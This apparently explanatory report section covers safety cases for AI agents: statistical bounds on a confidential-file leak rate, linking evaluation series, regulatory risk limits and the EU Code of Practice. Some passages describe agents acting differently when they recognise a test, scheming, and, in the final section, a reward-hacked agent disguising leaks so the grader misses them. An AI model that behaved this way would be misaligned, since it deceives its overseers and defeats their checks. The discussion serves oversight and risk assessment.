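After any of these changes, the developer has to decide whether to continue the old series of measurements or start a new one. There is no agreed standard for this decision, but the cases above suggest some rules:

| What changed | Link the series if | Start a new series if |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | At least one model has run in both harnesses, and the report states any assumption about the other | No model has run in both |
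| Mix of use | Every common use belongs to a stratum with a recently tested failure rate | A large share of use fits no tested stratum |
| Tools | The new tool does the same job as the old one, and overlap runs measure the difference | The new tool makes new kinds of failure possible |
| Exposure of the scenarios | Original scenarios and twins give similar failure rates | The twins fail clearly more often |
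| Evaluation awareness | Signs of awareness are about equally common in both rounds | They have become much more common |

A link is also uncertain. In the first example, the old model failed in 2.0% of runs in the old harness and 0.8% in the new one, so the developer would multiply old results by 0.4 to compare them with new ones. If each rate came from 1,000 independent runs, the 95% interval for this factor would be about 0.18 to 0.90. With 10,000 runs each, it would be about 0.31 to 0.52. These errors accumulate when a developer joins several links. After three links, each based on 1,000 runs per harness, the combined factor could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, which would hide most real improvements.

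The developer should therefore run the old and new setups side by side for at least one round and publish both results. Alcobaça and colleagues follow a similar rule at Nubank. They use the same simulator settings for the current agent and its possible replacements, and also apply any new evaluator to the current agent.

When a developer starts a new series, it should keep the old one available under its own label, with the date and the reason for the break. It should also set the conditions for a break before it sees the new results. Otherwise, it could hide a rise in failures by declaring that the old figures are no longer comparable.

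## What a safety case can claim from an estimated frequency

Once a company has comparable measurements, it can use them to support a claim in a safety case. It must also state which agent and period the claim covers, explain why the tests resemble real use, and decide in advance what would make it withdraw the claim.

### A worked argument for the file-sending agent

Suppose the company wants to release a new version of its agent and expects employees to give it 200,000 tasks over the next six months. The agent can send e-mail only when an employee switches on its mail tool, which happens in 5% of tasks, or about 10,000 times. The company decides it can tolerate an average of five leaks in that period, or 1 in 2,000 mail tasks. It therefore claims, with 95% confidence, that the new version will e-mail confidential material to an unauthorised recipient in fewer than 1 in 2,000 mail tasks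 over the six months, provided its tools and instructions stay the same. The claim covers ordinary requests from employees, not attempts by outsiders to trick the agent.

To support the claim, the company draws 10,000 mail tasks at random from the past year's logs and runs the new version once on each, in a copy of its systems. The grader flags 12 runs, but people who read them find no leaks. The grader could have missed some, however. It recognised 90 of 100 leaks that staff had staged, so its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 82%. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the company allows 2.5% for the test and 2.5% for the grader's sensitivity. With this stricter allowance, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 3.7:

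upper bound = 3.7 / (10,000 × 0.82) = 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200 mail tasks

This is just below the limit. The calculation also depends on several assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Assumption | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Future mail tasks will resemble the tested ones | The company sampled at random, and only 1% of recent tasks fit no known stratum | That share rises above 3% |
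| The copy of the company's systems is realistic | The old version made minor mistakes about equally often in the copy and in real use | The agent leaks in real use but not when the company replays the same task |
| The grader catches at least 82% of leaks | It recognised 90 of 100 staged leaks, including pasted and summarised text | People find many leaks in unflagged runs |
| The agent behaves no better in tests | It rarely showed signs of recognising a test | These signs become common |
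| The agent cannot send e-mail without the mail tool | Engineers inspected the code that removes the tool | The mail server records a message from a task without the tool |

The evidence that the copy is realistic is probably the weakest, because an environment that reproduces minor mistakes may still not reproduce leaks. The last assumption is the easiest to check because it concerns ordinary software rather than the model's behaviour.

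If the company confirms one leak in the first 2,000 mail tasks after release and adds those tasks to its test results, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 1,800, even if the company detects real leaks as reliably as the grader detected staged ones. The company would then no longer have the evidence for its claim and should suspend it, though the agent may still be within the limit. An agent that leaks in 1 of 4,000 mail tasks, half the limit, has a 39% chance of at least one leak in 2,000. Four leaks in the first 2,000 tasks would be evidence that the claim is false, since an agent exactly at the limit would have less than a 2% chance of leaking that often. The company should then switch off the mail tool.

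### What the 95% leaves out

When a developer says it is 95% confident that an agent's leak rate is below 1 in 2,000, it is describing the reliability of the test as well as the agent. Suppose the developer tests 100 agents, of which 80 leak slightly more often than this limit and 20 never leak. If each of the 80 has a 5% chance of passing, about four of them will pass, along with the 20 that never leak. The developer will then make its 95% confidence claim about roughly 24 agents, and about four of those claims, or one in six, will be false.

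The remaining doubt matters even more when the harm would be catastrophic. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in ten million, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. If the reviewer thinks the chance is otherwise 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is about 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. Almost all of that comes from the 5% doubt. A safety case for a catastrophic failure therefore has to include an estimate of how high the risk could be if its main argument is wrong.

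### Where a tolerable frequency comes from

The company chose its own limit of five leaks. For hazards to the public, a regulator often sets the limit. In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its limits on the risks that people living near a nuclear plant already face. The plant should raise neither their risk of dying in an accident nor their risk of dying of cancer by more than 0.1%. About 2 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, so a plant could add at most about 2 cancer deaths per million people a year.

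The Commission later endorsed a simpler benchmark of one core damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation, which engineers can check without calculating how far radiation would spread. The benchmark is consistent with the cancer goal if core damage would give people nearby no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer on average, because 2% of 1 in 10,000 is 2 in a million. It therefore depends on both a value judgement about added risk and an estimate of how core damage would affect people.

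*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from other regulators. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between such limits, British practice requires operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this principle, the file-sending company couldn't stop at 1 in 2,200 if asking employees to confirm each outside recipient would prevent half of the leaks at little cost.

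Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of these limits, so a safety case shouldn't present one of them as an agreed limit for AI. Developers also don't agree on which event a limit should apply to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the event in Buhl and colleagues' sketch kills at least 1,000 people. OpenAI says it considers the probability of harm, but its risk tiers describe what a model can do and set no maximum probability. Ziosi and colleagues find that this approach is common among frontier developers, but object that it often leaves out circumstances that affect the risk, such as who wants to misuse the model.

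Engineers can also estimate the consequences of core damage, but there is no AI event whose consequences they can estimate in the same way. An agent that escapes its containment might do nothing further or might cause a disaster. A rate per reactor also limits the total number of accidents better than a rate per running copy of a model would, because reactors take years to build. At the benchmark rate, 400 reactors would have one core damage accident every 25 years on average. An AI company could double the number of running copies, and with it the expected number of accidents, in weeks.

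Some developers instead judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases could reach about 2.6 times the original.

Multiplying probability by severity doesn't determine the limit either. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible chance would produce an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem. But if the severity is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk is disproportionate, so someone still has to decide what probability to tolerate.

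### Reviews, triggers and expiry dates

A safety case can become outdated even if nobody finds a mistake in it. Feakins and colleagues want developers to maintain the case from the start of development until they retire the system, and cite an older criticism of cases that become "shelf-ware". The file-sending company could schedule a review every three months and name the events that require an earlier one.

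A new model requires a new test. A tool for sharing folders requires both a new test and a broader failure rule. If employees start giving the agent twice as many mail tasks, the claim about leak frequency may still hold, but the expected number of leaks at the limit rises from five to ten, which is more than the company agreed to tolerate.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring indicators with thresholds set in advance. The company could track the share of tasks that fit no stratum, or the number of messages its mail filter blocks. Such indicators may reveal a change before a leak does.

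Evidence also needs an expiry date. Suppose the company counts only tests from the past 12 months and runs 2,500 new ones each quarter. By the time the original 10,000 expire, four quarterly rounds have replaced them, and the bound is unchanged if none contained a leak. If the company skipped a round, it would have only 7,500 tests and the bound would rise to about 1 in 1,700, so the claim would lapse even if no test had contained a leak. There is no standard expiry period for AI evidence, so the company has to justify its own, for instance by showing how quickly its mix of tasks has changed.

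### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice or in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It does not cover AI systems built on those models, so a company that builds an e-mail agent on another company's model would normally fall outside it.

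According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, providers that follow the chapter run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, monitor the model afterwards, and complete another assessment before updating their Model Report, which records the results.

Under the Code, a provider should estimate risks but doesn't have to give a failure frequency. Ziosi and colleagues note that the provider may use a probability distribution, a score, or a matrix with entries such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

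The Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment, for later changes, and for safeguards that may fail. The file-sending company has almost no margin. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT had a median error of a factor of 1.5, and allowing for an error of that size would raise the company's bound from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 1,500. The company would need about 13,500 failure-free tests instead of 10,000 to allow for that error, and about 190,000 to allow for the factor of 21 by which OpenAI underestimated calculator hacking. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave out such margins when they apply their capability thresholds. OpenAI says it includes them and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

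For models under the AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update the Model Report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that increase risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether an update is necessary. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

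The exception for unchanged capabilities would work poorly for a failure frequency, which can double because users give the same model riskier tasks. OpenAI's trigger for riskier uses could cover this case, but only if the company notices the change between scheduled decisions. The framework sets no numerical threshold for a "material" change, but it requires OpenAI to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. A developer could state one of these conditions as a number, such as four leaks in 2,000 tasks.

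### Risk models and guarantees

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, argue that a safety case cannot replace a quantified risk model, which traces the paths from a hazard to harm and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. A developer writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to argue that the system is safe, and may never examine some paths to harm. The worked argument, for example, covers e-mail but overlooks that the agent could save a confidential file in a folder that outsiders can open. An analyst who started from "an outsider has the file" and worked backwards would be more likely to find that path. Touzet and colleagues accept that a risk model can supply evidence for a safety case.

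They also want deterministic guarantees against the most severe harms, and argue that some of these harms must have zero probability. They reviewed five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all combine probabilities with fixed requirements. An aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, requires evidence that inspectors can check, such as test results and records of materials. It does not accept probabilistic risk assessments because nobody can verify them.

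These examples do not support a probability of zero. An aircraft that can climb with one failed engine can still crash if both fail. The guarantee covers only the conditions someone has chosen to specify. Touzet and colleagues concede that such guarantees are currently unworkable for advanced AI, because developers cannot list everything that might go wrong and models can find ways around rules. They call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

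Until then, developers can guarantee some properties of the software around a model. An agent without the mail tool cannot send e-mail, however it behaves, as long as the code that removes the tool works. For a catastrophic failure, such a restriction could be much stronger evidence than any feasible number of tests, but it protects only against failures that occur through the paths it blocks.

### Evidence from the whole life of the system

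Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier AI begin too late. Developers test a finished model, find no unacceptable behaviour, and conclude that it is safe to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. They also criticise developers for citing the record of safety cases in other industries while leaving out the methods behind it.

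The worked argument is partly open to this criticism because most of its evidence comes from testing a finished agent. To answer it, the company would keep a hazard log, starting before development, that records possible sources of harm and what it has done about each. It would also explain why it chose a separate mail tool and how it trained the agent to check recipients, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk of up to five leaks. Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument of this kind for weapons-related capabilities and for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, they divide the evidence into what is gathered during development, at deployment and after deployment.

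Developers can reply that they know much less than aircraft engineers about how design decisions affect failures. An engineer can calculate how a thicker part will change the load on a wing, but a developer who removes a set of documents from the training data has to measure the change in an agent's leak rate, because nobody can calculate it. AI safety cases therefore rely more on testing. Some AI proposals also cover the period before deployment. In 2024, UK AISI defined a safety case as an argument about a particular training or deployment context, and OpenAI's 2026 guidelines apply to training itself.

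Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments and doubt that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will work for frontier AI, but their example of risk reduction depends on a frequency. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Whether it is acceptable depends on how many opportunities to scheme the model will have and what it could do with each. For a catastrophic failure, records of careful development could show that a developer addressed known hazards, but not how likely unknown hazards are.

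### False precision and training to the target

Numbers can also hide uncertainty, Ziosi and colleagues warn, especially when a company uses them to compare very different risks. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, share this concern and recommend reporting uncertainty explicitly. They describe a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, which runs from merely identifying a hazard to drawing several curves of probability against damage. Curves that lie far apart show that the sources or experts disagree, which a single average would conceal.

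Verbal estimates can obscure even more than numerical ones, since one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000. For the file-sending agent, the upper bound and the table of assumptions largely answer the objection, because a reader can see how the company reached 1 in 2,200 and recalculate it assuming a less sensitive grader. The objection is much stronger against a claim of 1 in ten million a year. By the rule of three, supporting that claim from operating experience alone would take about 30 million years without a failure. Supporting it with less experience requires a model of how the harm would happen, such as an event tree, and judgements that may be wrong by large factors. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit such risks at all, because a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

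A published limit may also become a target for training. Suppose an earlier version of the agent leaks in 100 of every 100,000 mail tasks and the grader detects 90 of those leaks. The developer trains the agent on the grader's verdicts until it flags none. If training eliminates 45 of the 90 and the agent disguises the other 45 in summaries that the grader misses, 55 leaks remain, including the ten that the grader missed before training. The agent then leaks about once in 1,800 mail tasks, which exceeds the limit, but the company would still get its bound of 1 in 2,200 from 10,000 tests without a confirmed leak. Ziosi and colleagues describe the general problem as reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit flaws in its training signal.

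Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the final scenarios and grader out of training, having people read a sample of unflagged runs, and comparing the result with leaks in real use. These precautions work reasonably well for a failure that happens several times a year, but they are much weaker for a catastrophic one, because the first failure in real use may be the disaster.
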